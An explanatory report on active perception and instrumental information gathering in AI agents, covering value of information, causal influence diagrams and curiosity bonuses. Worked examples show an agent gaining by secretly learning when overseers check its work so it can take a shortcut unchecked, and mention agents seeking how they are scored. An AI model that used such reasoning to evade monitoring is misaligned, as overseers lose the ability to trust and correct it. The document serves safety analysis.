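# Active perception and instrumental information gathering in AI agents

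## What is active perception, and why could it be a safety problem?

Active perception is when an agent chooses what, when, where and how to sense. A robot that walks round a table to see behind a bowl is doing this, as is a software agent that decides which files in a folder to open, whereas a fixed camera just records whatever passes in front of it. Roboticists have worked on the idea since about 1970, mostly to make machines see better. It matters for AI safety because an agent that chooses what it senses also partly chooses what it knows, and its designers may not have meant it to know everything within reach. The agent might gather information that its task does not need, which would be much more worrying if it did so because the information served some other end.

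### Origin and definition

The engineering of active perception goes back to Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. Shakey could plan how to use its cameras, range-finders and bumpers for a given task. *Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) credits J. Martin Tenenbaum, a member of the Shakey team, with perhaps the earliest doctoral thesis on the subject. In Tenenbaum's 1970 system, the computer adjusted the camera's settings as part of recognising what was in view.

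The roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy made the case for treating active perception as a research programme of its own. In *Active Perception*, Bajcsy (1988) argued that perception explores and probes, whereas most machine vision of the time analysed pictures without controlling how they were taken. "We do not just see, we look," she wrote: pupils adjust, eyes converge, heads turn, and people put on spectacles. She treated perception as a control problem, in which the strategy for acquiring new data depends on the system's current interpretation of the data it has. In *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics*, Bajcsy (1989) distinguished active perception from the use of "active sensors", the engineering term for devices such as radar and sonar that emit a signal and measure what comes back. Active perception can use an ordinary camera, provided the system changes the camera's state on purpose and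 according to a strategy.

The 2016 definition from Bajcsy and colleagues is the one that most later work can share. An agent perceives actively if it knows why it is sensing, and then chooses what to sense and determines how, when and where. Bajcsy and colleagues admit that almost any intelligent agent meets at least one of these five conditions, so they require the agent to work out the "why" as it goes and then control at least one of the other four. A fixed loop of camera movements does not qualify. In their example, a robot is making a Greek salad in a cluttered kitchen. The plan calls for a knife, so the robot scans for a region likely to contain one. If no knife is in view, it changes position or moves objects, and finds the knife behind a bowl.

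*Active Visual Perception*, a recent review by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), draws the same boundary. It points out that a robot following a route receives new images all the time, and that these may be only a by-product of its movement. Sensing becomes active only when the robot chooses an action partly for the visual evidence it expects to gain. The same trajectory can therefore be active perception in one robot and not in another. This makes robots harder to supervise, because a recording of the movement doesn't include the reason for it.

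### Belief, entropy and information gain

An agent has to choose where to look only because its environment is partially observed, meaning that its sensors capture less than the full state of the world. The standard mathematical model of this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the model from operations research into AI. The agent in a POMDP keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state the world may be in. After every action and observation, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of states that made the observation likely and lowers the probability of the rest.

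One of their simple examples is a corridor of four squares, of which the third is the goal. The robot recognises the goal when it stands on it, but the other three squares look alike, and it starts by giving each of them a probability of one third. When it tries to move, it goes the right way nine times in ten and the opposite way otherwise, and it stays put if it hits an end wall. The robot steps east and does not see the goal, so its probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another step east without seeing the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Moving has made the robot fairly sure that it is at the east end.

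Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. In bits, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible states, where p is the probability of each state. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, and *n* equally likely possibilities have log₂ *n* bits. In the corridor, entropy falls from 1.58 bits to 1.37 and then to 1.09.

A sensing action is any action an agent takes to obtain an observation, such as turning a camera or reading a file. Its information gain is the current entropy of the agent's belief minus the average entropy afterwards, taken over the observations it might make. A single observation can leave the agent less certain than before, but the average entropy afterwards is never higher than the current entropy. *Theoretical perspectives on active sensing* (Yang, Wolpert and Lengyel, 2016) gives an equivalent form that is often easier to think with. It is the agent's uncertainty about what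 it will see, minus the uncertainty about what it will see that would remain if it already knew what it is trying to find out. For example, an agent looking for a cup gains no information about where it is by looking at a screen full of static. The static is very hard to predict, but knowing where the cup is would not make it any easier to predict.

### The cup and the study door

Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup. The cup is equally likely to be in any of four cupboards, so the robot starts with log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Before it sets off, it can take one look from one of three places.

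From the first place, the robot can see into two cupboards. Half the time the cup is in one of them and no uncertainty remains. The other half, it is in one of the two cupboards the robot cannot see, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. On average 0.5 bits remain, so the robot gains 1.5 bits by looking from there.

From the second place, the robot can see into one cupboard. It has a one in four chance of finding the cup there. Otherwise, three cupboards remain possible, and the uncertainty is 1.58 bits. On average, 1.19 bits of uncertainty remain, so the expected information gain is 0.81 bits.

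From the third place, the robot can see a document on a desk through the open door of a study. The document is equally likely to be any of eight, so reading its title gives the robot log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, but none about the cup.

| View | Gain about the cup | Gain about anything |
|---|---|---|
| Two cupboards | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| One cupboard | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Study door | 0 bits | 3 bits |

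An agent rewarded for information about the cup ignores the door, but an agent rewarded for information about anything prefers to look through it, because that yields twice the reward of the best view of the cupboards. The two agents use the same formula and differ only in the variable whose entropy they compute. More generally, according to Yang and colleagues, a planner that counts only the variables that the task's reward depends on gathers information for the task, while a planner that disregards the task follows what they call a curiosity-driven strategy. Looking through the door is *unneeded sensing*, sensing that yields information the assigned task does not require.

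Curtis, Kaelbling and Jain (2022), in *Task-Directed Exploration in Continuous POMDPs for Robotic Manipulation of Articulated Objects*, observe that a robot which tries to reduce all of its uncertainty about a cabinet will handle every drawer to learn how each one moves, even when the job needs only one drawer. To avoid this, they built a planner that imagines several worlds consistent with what the robot has seen, makes a plan for each, and tests each plan in the other worlds. The planner gets extra reward for observations that distinguish worlds needing different plans, but not for distinguishing worlds where the same plan works. In one simulated test, an agent unsure of its position had to reach a goal shaped like a vertical strip, and could touch one wall to learn its height and another to learn its horizontal position. A planner with a general reward for lower entropy removed all of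 its uncertainty before heading for the goal. The new planner removed only its uncertainty about horizontal position, which was what it needed to reach the strip.

The same thing happens in active learning, where an algorithm picks which examples people should label for it. A popular score for picking them, BALD, rewards information about the model's internal parameters, whether or not that information is useful. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) found that BALD can favour the most obscure and least relevant examples. Accuracy got worse as the pool of candidates grew, because a larger pool contains more such examples. The paper also constructs a case in which the score goes to infinity while the information gained about the predictions of interest goes to zero. It proposes scoring each example by how much its label should reveal about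 the predictions the model will actually have to make.

Both systems wasted effort, in a simulator or on a dataset, and in both cases the solution was to specify which uncertainty mattered. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) describes a simple way to do this, due to Spaan and colleagues, in which the agent guesses at a hidden state alongside each ordinary action and earns reward for guessing correctly. The agent is then rewarded for certainty only about what the designers have asked it to guess. Current robot designs often take a similar approach. According to the survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), they weigh the effort of moving to a viewpoint against the expected information gain about one specific unresolved variable, and do not treat all unexplored areas as equally valuable.

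All this assumes a task defined well enough that we know which variable matters, but some designers of software agents are moving away from such tasks. In *Agents in the Large*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026) propose an architecture for persistent agents, which are language-model systems that serve the same user over a long period. They argue that between jobs, no current objective fully specifies what the agent must perceive. They want the agent to keep monitoring the user's activities and the computer environment, and to infer needs the user has not yet voiced. This is a reasonable thing to want from an assistant, but it makes "information the task does not require" hard to define, so an overseer would have little basis for objecting to a particular observation.

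### Information as a means, and the hidden channel

*Instrumental information gathering* means seeking information because it helps to reach some further goal. A robot does this if it reads the document on the desk because the contents help with another task, but not if it reads the document only because it is rewarded for gaining information. Most instrumental information gathering is harmless, and an agent that did none would be useless. The salad robot, for example, looks for a knife so that it can cut a cucumber. The behavior becomes a problem when it serves a goal that nobody assigned.

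Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts information among the goals that theorists have proposed as *convergent*, meaning useful for a wide range of final goals. The general argument is that an agent that learns something for free can ignore it and still do whatever it could have done before, so free information never shrinks its options and may widen them. Tarsney qualifies this, since information is almost never literally free and most real choices involve trade-offs. Whether a fact is worth what the agent gives up to learn it depends on its value of information, the rise in expected reward from learning the fact before deciding.

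The safety argument also needs the idea of a *hidden channel*, a way for information to reach the agent through sensing choices that do not affect its task reward and that its overseers do not examine. The term does not imply that anyone is sending secret messages. Suppose that two equally long routes lead to the cupboards and one of them passes the study. The reward depends only on the cup and the time taken, so it is the same for both routes. An overseer who reads in the log that the robot walked to the kitchen and fetched the cup has no reason to ask about the desk.

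POMDP theory suggests that hidden channels should be easy for an agent to find. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the model does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. The corridor robot located itself by walking. A software agent that lists a folder to find one file learns the names of all the others. Overseers therefore cannot rely on logging and reviewing a separate class of "looking" actions. They would have to check what else ordinary actions revealed to the agent.

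### Four links from sensing to harm

For active perception to lead to catastrophic harm by this route, four things have to be true of the same agent:

1. It has a reason to want the information.
2. It controls its own sensing.
3. The sensing passes for ordinary task behaviour.
4. It uses the information against its overseers' wishes.

"Want" is shorthand here that covers both an agent trained with a curiosity bonus (extra reward for novel or informative observations) and an agent for which the information serves some further goal. Active perception by definition includes control over sensing, but the degree of control varies. A robot that can only tilt its camera has much less control than an agent with unrestricted access to a file system.

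Harm to privacy requires only links 2 and 3, control over sensing and sensing that nobody notices. It doesn't require scheming. Even a perfectly docile robot may wander past the study out of a habit left over from training and store images it has no use for. The document's owner has then lost some privacy, and loses more if the images leak or the manufacturer's staff look through them.

Active perception leads to catastrophic harm only if four conditions hold: the agent has a reason to want certain information, it controls its own sensing, its search doesn't look suspicious, and it uses what it learns to do harm. For example, an agent might learn during routine work which of its actions the monitoring software records, and later do something forbidden that the software doesn't record. Without a reason to want that information, the agent would find it only by luck and would have no plan to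 use it. Without control over its sensing, it couldn't go and find out. If the search looked odd, someone might stop it. And if the agent found out but then did nothing its overseers would mind, it would have caused no catastrophe.

The last link is the most disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the known examples of misaligned goals don't support a forecast of catastrophe, though it accepts that such goals may be hard to detect because advanced systems are complex and a misaligned agent may have an incentive to deceive. In one example, an agent collects keys and ignores the chests it should be opening. The paper notes that any current language model can explain why this is a mistake. It argues that no case known when it appeared in June 2026 came close to the degree of misalignment that the catastrophic argument requires, and that many of the cases involve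 very simple systems. This is a serious objection to the full chain. It also weakens the first link when the agent is supposed to want the information because of a misaligned goal. It doesn't affect the privacy concern, which doesn't depend on the agent's goals.

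## When does an agent have a reason to seek information?

An agent has a reason to seek a fact when the value of information is positive, that is, when it expects to do better by learning the fact before deciding. The decision theorist Ronald Howard introduced this measure in 1966. van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, express it as a comparison between two versions of the same problem. In one version the agent observes a variable X before it decides, and in the other it doesn't:

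value of information of X = V*(X observed) − V*(X not observed)

V* is the highest expected reward that any policy can reach, where a policy is a rule that picks an action for each possible observation. If the same action is best whatever X turns out to be, V* is the same with or without observing X, so observing X has no value to the agent, even if the result is surprising.

### Checked and unchecked work

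Suppose a software agent can do a job honestly or take a shortcut. Honest work always earns a reward of 6. The shortcut earns a reward of 10 if nobody checks the work and 0 if somebody does, and the agent assigns these two cases equal probability.

| | Nobody checks | Somebody checks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Look first, then choose | 10 | 6 | 8 |

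Without looking, the agent does best to work honestly and expects a reward of 6. If it can first find out whether anybody will check, it takes the shortcut when nobody will and works honestly otherwise, so it expects 8. The value of information is the difference, 2, and the agent would give up as much as 2 units of reward to find out. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) notes that, in general, this difference only approximates what a decision maker would pay. Here it is exact, because what the agent gives up is subtracted from the same reward that it is averaging.

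Knowing whether anybody checks is worth nothing if checking does not affect the payoffs, or if honest work pays 11, because then the agent works honestly either way. So the agent has a reason to find out about checks only if it would behave differently without them. Sometimes that is harmless. For example, an agent might reasonably write longer explanations when it knows that a person will read them. In this job, though, looking is valuable only because it lets the agent take the shortcut safely.

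The value of looking also depends on how often the overseers check. It is zero if they always check or never check, because then the agent has nothing to find out. It peaks at 2.4 when they check 40% of jobs and falls to 0.4 when they check 90%. When they check half of jobs, the value stays at 2 however much they raise the fine for getting caught, because an agent that knows when the checks are coming never pays the fine.

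An unreliable clue may be worth nothing. Suppose the agent can read a message that has an 80% chance of correctly predicting whether anybody will check. When the message predicts no check, the shortcut yields an average reward of 8, so reading it first raises the agent's expected reward from 6 to 7. If the message is right only 60% of the time, the shortcut yields an average of 6 even when the message predicts no check, and the agent can get that by working honestly. The weaker message still gives an information gain of about 0.03 bits, so an agent rewarded for information would read it, but an agent that cared only about its reward from the task would have no reason to.

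### Good's theorem and where it fails

The agent in this example can't lose by looking, as long as looking is free. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for a very broad class of decisions, free information never lowers expected utility, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change the decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of this idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

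The proof is short, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, goes through it line by line. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for every possible answer to its question, so the best it can get is the *maximum of the averages*. An agent that learns the answer first can pick the best act for each answer, which gives it the *average of the maxima*. The second number is never smaller than the first, since the agent can always ignore the answer. In the job above, the numbers are:

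choose now: max(½·6 + ½·6, ½·10 + ½·0) = 6

look first: ½·max(6, 10) + ½·max(6, 0) = 8

The proof works only if looking does not itself lower the agent's utility, and does not change the payoffs of the available acts or the chances of the events that those payoffs depend on. The agent must also update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the act with the highest expected utility.

Schwarz gives four cases in which more information makes things worse even though the agent reasons well. In one, adapted from Bradley and Steele, you are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and someone offers to tell you who the novel's villain is. You prefer to choose without knowing. If you were told, you would be aware that you knew the villain's identity, and that awareness would ruin the suspense.

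In another case, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you would pick if left to yourself, and has put a dollar in that one. You are then offered a note that correctly names the box with the dollar 90% of the time. If you ignore the note, you can expect the whole dollar, but if you read it, you will follow it and expect 90 cents. This argument assumes causal decision theory, under which an agent judges an act by what it would cause. The example is artificial, but a practical counterpart arises when somebody has already arranged things to suit what the agent does by default.

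For an AI agent under supervision, the most important failures are strategic, where other people react to what the agent knows. Suppose the overseers check 20% of jobs. An agent that doesn't look at the inspection schedule takes the shortcut and has an expected payoff of 8. If it can read the schedule secretly, its expected payoff rises to 9.2. But if the overseers can see from the log that it opened the schedule, and they check every agent that does, the best it can get after looking is 6. Compared with not looking, the agent gains 1.2 by looking secretly and loses 2 by looking openly, so an agent with a reason to look may also have a reason to hide that it looked.

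Game theorists have found many situations in which information leaves a player worse off. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of games where moving first is an advantage and the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move. In a game of chicken, for instance, a driver who sees that the other has thrown away the steering wheel has to swerve. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and Zamir, 1997) shows that information can help both players, help only the player who receives it, help only the player who doesn't, or hurt both. Zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, are an exception, but only under a certain condition.

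### Reading incentives from a diagram

Designers need probabilities and payoffs to calculate the value of information, and they often don't have them. But they may still know roughly what causes what. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to use this causal knowledge alone to identify which variables an agent could benefit from observing.

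A *causal influence diagram* is a network of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. It has *decision nodes*, which the agent chooses, *utility nodes*, which the agent tries to maximise, and *chance nodes* for everything else. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before it decides. The agent has an *observation incentive* for a variable if the variable has positive value of information, meaning that adding an arrow from it to the decision would raise the agent's maximum expected utility.

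Their main example is a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The decision is the calorie intake and the utility is the person's fitness. Physical activity affects fitness, but the system can't observe it. It sees a step count from a fitness tracker, and an estimate of walking distance that somebody has computed from the step count alone. The arrows are:

- physical activity → fitness
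- physical activity → step count
- step count → estimated distance
- step count → calorie intake
- estimated distance → calorie intake
- calorie intake → fitness

The test relies on *d-separation*, a way to tell from the arrows whether one variable could provide information about another, given what the agent already knows. In a chain such as activity → step count → estimated distance, or a fork such as step count ← activity → fitness, each end variable can provide information about the other unless the agent already knows the middle one. When two arrows meet at the same variable, its two causes can provide information about each other only if the agent knows that variable or something further downstream. For example, if a tracker shows few steps and you learn that it misses half of them, you should conclude that its owner was more active than you thought.

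To test a variable X, which must not itself be an effect of the decision:

1. Mark the decision and everything the agent already observes, apart from X.
2. Follow the arrows forward from the decision to a utility node. If there is no such route, the decision doesn't affect the reward and no information is worth having.
3. From the utility node, try to reach X. You may go backwards along the arrows through unmarked nodes, and turn forwards at any of them. Going forwards, you may also pass only through unmarked nodes, but on reaching a marked one you may turn back against the arrows.
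4. If you can reach X, the diagram allows an observation incentive for it. If no route reaches X, it doesn't.

Physical activity passes the test because it is one step back from fitness. Step count also passes, because a route goes back from fitness to activity and then forward to step count. Estimated distance fails because the only promising route to it goes through step count, which is now marked and so blocks the route. This result is correct, since the estimate is calculated from the step count, which the system already has.

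If an agent has an incentive for a variable it already observes, such as step count, its best decision may depend on that variable. If it can't observe the variable, as with physical activity, the incentive may lead it to estimate the value from what it can see. Everitt and colleagues add that if the diagram only approximates reality, the agent may also find a way to observe the variable directly, like a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards.

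In the inspection example, the diagram has arrows to the reward from the agent's choice and from "somebody checks". There is an observation incentive for checking, and for anything that provides evidence about it. If the inspector's calendar determines when checks happen, there is an observation incentive for the calendar, and for an email that someone wrote after reading it. Hiding the inspection schedule therefore still leaves the agent with a reason to look at every other source of information about it. These sources stop being useful only when the agent learns for certain whether anybody will check, or when checking no longer affects its reward.

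Everitt and colleagues also asked which variables an agent would benefit from *changing*. Some changes help directly, as when more physical activity makes the person fitter. Others help by improving the agent's information. Upgrading the tracker's firmware, for example, would make the step count more accurate, so the calorie system could give better advice. They call this an *incentive for information*. It exists if the variable has two connections to the utility after the arrows from observations that failed the earlier test are removed. The first follows the arrows from the variable through the decision to the utility. The second doesn't simply follow the arrows forward. For the firmware, it goes through the step count to physical activity and on to fitness.

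A system can have an incentive to observe something without having an incentive to change it. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of physical activity, so the system might have an incentive to observe them, but dirtying them by other means would not make anybody fitter. Improving the distance estimate would not help the system either, because it doesn't need the estimate.

The calorie system has a reason to improve its sensor, but its diagram includes no action that would do so. In active perception, an agent that chooses where to point a camera can already improve what it senses, because its sensing actions change what the next observation will contain. It can clean the lens, turn towards the inspector's desk or ask for access to another folder, and in each case the better view may justify the action.

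An agent's incentive to observe something depends on its objective, so an observer may not be able to infer the incentive from the data the agent uses. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary universities that both look at which department an applicant has chosen. One wants to fit the right number of students into each department. The other secretly wants to change the balance of men and women, and uses the choice of department as a clue to gender. Only the second may have an observation incentive for gender.

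### Several decisions and limited memory

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, gave what they describe as the first correct proof that the test for value of information is *complete* when there is a single decision. Whenever a variable passes the test, some set of probabilities and payoffs fits the diagram and makes the variable worth observing, so no test based on the arrows alone could do better.

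The 2021 paper also distinguishes having a reason to learn a fact from responding to it. In its example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. Race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grade, but gender has no effect on either. The predictor has no reason to find out an applicant's race because it already has the school as an input, but its best predictions still vary with race, through the school. Hiding the school would stop the predictions from varying with race, but could make race worth learning. Designers who try to remove an incentive by blocking one source of information can therefore give an agent a reason to look for another.

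A single decision models active perception poorly, because the agent decides where to look and then what to do. van Merwijk and colleagues proved the first complete test for several decisions. Their test removes arrows that can't carry useful information, one at a time, rechecking the diagram after each removal because cutting one arrow can make another useless. A fact passes the test if its arrow to the decision remains. In one of their examples, an agent could look at a fact early and pass it on to a later decision, but looking early has no value if the agent will also see the fact when it makes the later decision.

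Their proof covers *soluble* diagrams, in which the agent can work out its best choice at each step without knowing what rule it followed earlier. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions meets this condition, but one that forgets may not. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) made partial progress on the forgetful case in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. In their simplest example, an agent sees a coin, makes a first choice, forgets the coin and must then name the side it showed. If the agent can see its first choice, it can use that choice to record the side and always be right. Otherwise it is right half the time. An agent's record of its own actions can therefore be worth seeking. The paper left open whether the best available test for such agents is complete.

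Designers should want to keep some of these incentives. Van Merwijk and colleagues applied their test to a model in which a human suggests actions to an AI, and found that the AI can benefit from observing the suggestions because they tell it what the human wants. Carey and colleagues point out that if no useful observation carries an overseer's correction to the agent, some optimal policies ignore the correction. Designers therefore can't make an agent safe by making all information about its overseers worthless to it. They would want the agent to have a reason to learn what its overseers are asking for, but not whether they are watching.

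### Does almost any goal make information useful?

So far the agent's reward has been known, but the claim that information is a convergent goal also covers agents whose final goals nobody knows. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different goals would try to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom's 2012 version, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, includes better knowledge among the convergent goals.

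Good's theorem supports this claim better for knowledge than for, say, money, because it applies to an agent with any goal. But it shows only that free information does no harm. To predict that agents will make an effort to learn a fact, one has to show that learning it would change what they do.

How often learning a fact would change an agent's best choice depends on how many options the agent has. Suppose an agent chooses among *n* options, a fact could be either true or false, and we assign a random payoff to each option in each case. The same option is best in both cases with probability 1/*n*, so learning the fact would be useful for half of these random goals if the agent has two options, and for nine-tenths if it has ten. In this model, the more options an agent has, the closer it comes to being true that learning the fact would be useful for almost any goal.

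The weak point is the random payoffs, because they make every fact matter to every goal. Nearly all facts are irrelevant to a real goal. A robot fetching a cup has many possible routes, but the title of the document in the study doesn't affect which one is best. It is plausible that nearly every goal makes *some* information useful, but much less plausible that any *particular* fact is useful for nearly every goal. Facts about oversight may be an exception, since overseers can stop an agent from pursuing many different goals. But an agent that would do the same thing with or without supervision has no use for these facts.

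In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask what is the most that a given piece of information could multiply an agent's expected payoff, for any goal whose payoffs are never negative. In their example, a buyer can't tell whether a used car is good or bad. An inspection could at most double the buyer's expected payoff, whatever the buyer cares about. The inspection example given earlier in this report also has two possibilities and two actions, so learning about the check could at most double the agent's expected reward. With the payoffs given there, it raises the expected reward by a third, from 6 to 8.

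A low maximum would reassure a designer who doesn't know what an agent wants, because it would hold for every goal the model allows. But the maximum is hard to compute. Berker and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete even for an agent with perfect memory, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The problem becomes manageable when each observation leaves only a few situations that the agent can't tell apart.

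Bostrom allowed that knowledge is not always useful. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and learning may take more time or effort than it is worth. An agent may also have a final goal that requires it not to know something, or be in a strategic situation where ignorance helps. Most of these exceptions match conditions of Good's theorem, and the last two correspond to the crime novel and the inspection schedule. The exception for time and effort probably matters most in practice, since gathering information almost always takes some.

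Other philosophers have questioned how much the thesis predicts. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks which choices would be rational for an agent whose desires were picked at random, and finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards keeping one's current desires. In a comment on a draft about the same question, Gallow says that plans that keep more options open are favoured because there are more of them, but disfavoured because they are less predictable. Gallow doesn't know which effect is stronger in general. "Look, then decide" is a plan of this kind. With two acts and a yes-or-no question, there are four ways to act on the answer and only two ways to act without looking. Good's theorem settles whether to look first only when looking uses up nothing the agent values.

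Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that agents will seek power, but the claim may not predict much, because one often can't tell which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. The same problem arises for information. A map of a building and a list of its staff are both informative, and which is more useful depends on the agent's plans. Tarsney finds the claim about power more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It is unclear whether there is a similar exception for knowledge.

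Other objections apply less directly. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, but an agent whose goals may change can still benefit from information about its current decision. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Good's theorem offers one possible account for knowledge, which is that it promotes a goal by raising expected utility, but the theorem applies only to agents that maximise expected utility.

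### Why an incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goal from the claim that the agent is likely to pursue it, which Bostrom's thesis conflates. Causal influence diagrams bear only on the first claim, because all the results above are proofs about optimal policies, and a trained agent's policy may be far from optimal.

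Training can easily fail to teach an agent to look for information, even when looking would be useful. Suppose that, in the example above, finding out about checks lowers the reward by 1. An agent that looks and then uses what it learns has an expected reward of 7, compared with 6 for an agent that works honestly without looking. But an agent that looks and still works honestly gets only 5, and one that looks and always takes the shortcut gets 4. Looking therefore raises the reward only once the agent has also learned to act on what it sees. A training process that makes small changes and keeps those that raise the reward could settle on honest work and never find the better policy. An agent built on a language model might not need trial and error, because it could work out the better policy from what it has read about audits. Some software agents have looked for how they were scored, though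 no diagram could have shown in advance that they would.

Whether an agent seeks information also depends on what it believes. An agent that doesn't know inspections happen won't look for the schedule, however much it would gain. Everitt and colleagues list this as a limitation of their 2019 method, along with the assumption of perfect rationality, which they call almost always unrealistic. They also note that a diagram can overstate incentives, because it shows only that a fact would be useful under some probabilities and payoffs, which may not be the real ones. In their 2021 paper, they acknowledge that the arrows don't show how strong an incentive is, such as whether reading the calendar would gain an agent a thousandth of a point or double its reward.

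A diagram that shows *no* incentive doesn't guarantee that an agent won't seek the information either. The agent could do as well as possible without it, but a trained agent might still look out of habit, or because of a curiosity bonus that the designers left out of the diagram. The diagram may also be missing an arrow. Everitt and colleagues mention a 2014 demonstration in which somebody made the game *Super Mario World* run arbitrary code with a sequence of moves alone. A designer who drew a diagram from the rules of the game would have left out that route from the controller to the score, and could also miss a route from a camera to the inspector's desk.

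## Do curiosity rewards produce information-seeking that nobody wanted?

They do, but in the known cases the information was mostly useless to the agents that sought it. Designers add a curiosity bonus when the task reward is so rare that an agent acting at random would hardly ever find it, as in a maze that pays only at the exit. The agent then learns from the sum

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity bonus

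where β sets how much the bonus counts. An agent that cares only about its task has a reason to look when a fact could change its decision. An agent with a curiosity bonus earns reward for looking whether or not it can use what it sees.

### How the bonuses work

The oldest kind of bonus pays for *prediction error*. While it acts, the agent trains a model f to predict its next observation x′ from its current observation x and its action a. The bonus is the squared size of the mistake:

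‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here φ turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called features, so the model doesn't have to predict every pixel. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) uses the prediction error to measure *surprisal*, which is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. The error should be large in places the agent has seldom visited and shrink as the agent gets to know them.

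*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduces a bonus for observations that seem new to the agent. A network h with fixed random weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers, and a second network g trains on the agent's experience to produce the same numbers. The bonus is ‖g(x) − h(x)‖². Neural networks make larger errors on inputs unlike those they have trained on, so a large error suggests that the observation is new. The agent doesn't have to predict what happens next, so unpredictability alone doesn't raise the bonus.

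A simpler bonus uses *visit counts*. If the agent has been in a state n times, the bonus is 1/n or 1/√n. In a large world, hardly any state comes up twice, so designers use pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the agent has seen similar states.

*Information gain* pays for the drop in entropy of the agent's belief about how its environment works:

H(belief before the observation) − H(belief after it)

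Nobody can compute this exactly for a large neural network. A common substitute is to train several models on the same experience and reward the agent for going where their predictions disagree.

*Learning progress* rewards improvement in the agent's model, measured as the model's error before an update minus its error afterward. If the model stops improving, the bonus stops, even if the error is still large.

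*Empowerment* appears in the same literature but rewards control more than information. It is the mutual information between an action and the state that follows, H(a) − H(a | x′), with both terms conditioned on the current state. It is high when the agent has many available actions and each has a recognisable effect. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, describe earlier experiments in which agents with this reward barricaded themselves against flowing lava or hid from predators in a corner, because an agent that gets caught can no longer affect anything.

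### A coin and a corridor

Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin in front of the agent at every step. The best possible model gives each side a probability of one half, so every toss has a surprisal of −log₂ ½ = 1 bit, however many tosses the agent has already seen. A nearby corridor is equally likely to have any of eight layouts. The first look down it gives a reward of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but looking again gives none because the agent already knows the layout.

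An agent that watches the coin earns one bit per step. Visiting the corridor earns it 3 bits in total, so the trip is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than three steps. The coin therefore permanently stops the agent from exploring anywhere that yields less than one bit per step.

The other bonuses treat the coin differently:

| Bonus | Formula | Reward for the hundredth toss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, as surprisal | −log₂ p | 1 bit |
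| Random network distillation | ‖g(x) − h(x)‖² | close to 0 |
| Visit count | 1/√n | about 0.14 |
| Information gain | H(before) − H(after) | 0, if the agent knows the coin is fair |
| Learning progress | old error − new error | about 0 |

The figure for visit counts assumes that each side of the coin has come up about fifty times. A coin is an easy case for visit counts and random network distillation because it has only two sides, and the agent soon gets used to both. A screen full of static is harder because it never shows the same picture twice.

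### The noisy television

Researchers call this weakness the *noisy-TV problem*. It was a thought experiment until 2018, when Burda and colleagues tested it. They had first trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, mostly video games. With one choice of features, the curious agents scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, although they never received the score as a reward. The researchers suggest that curiosity helped because game designers show players new things as they progress. They didn't see agents fixate on noise in the games, so they designed an environment with a television to bring out the problem.

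The agent was placed in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where it could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room furthest from its start. With only this reward, it never found the goal, so it had no reward to learn from. With an added bonus for prediction error, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

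The experiment tested two kinds of features. *Random features* come from an untrained network. *Inverse-dynamics features* come from a network that learns to tell which action the agent took by comparing the observations before and after it. These features should leave out anything the agent can't affect, such as leaves moving in the wind. But the agent held the television's remote control, so it could affect the picture on the screen. The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features, though some agents learned to reach the goal consistently when training ran long enough.

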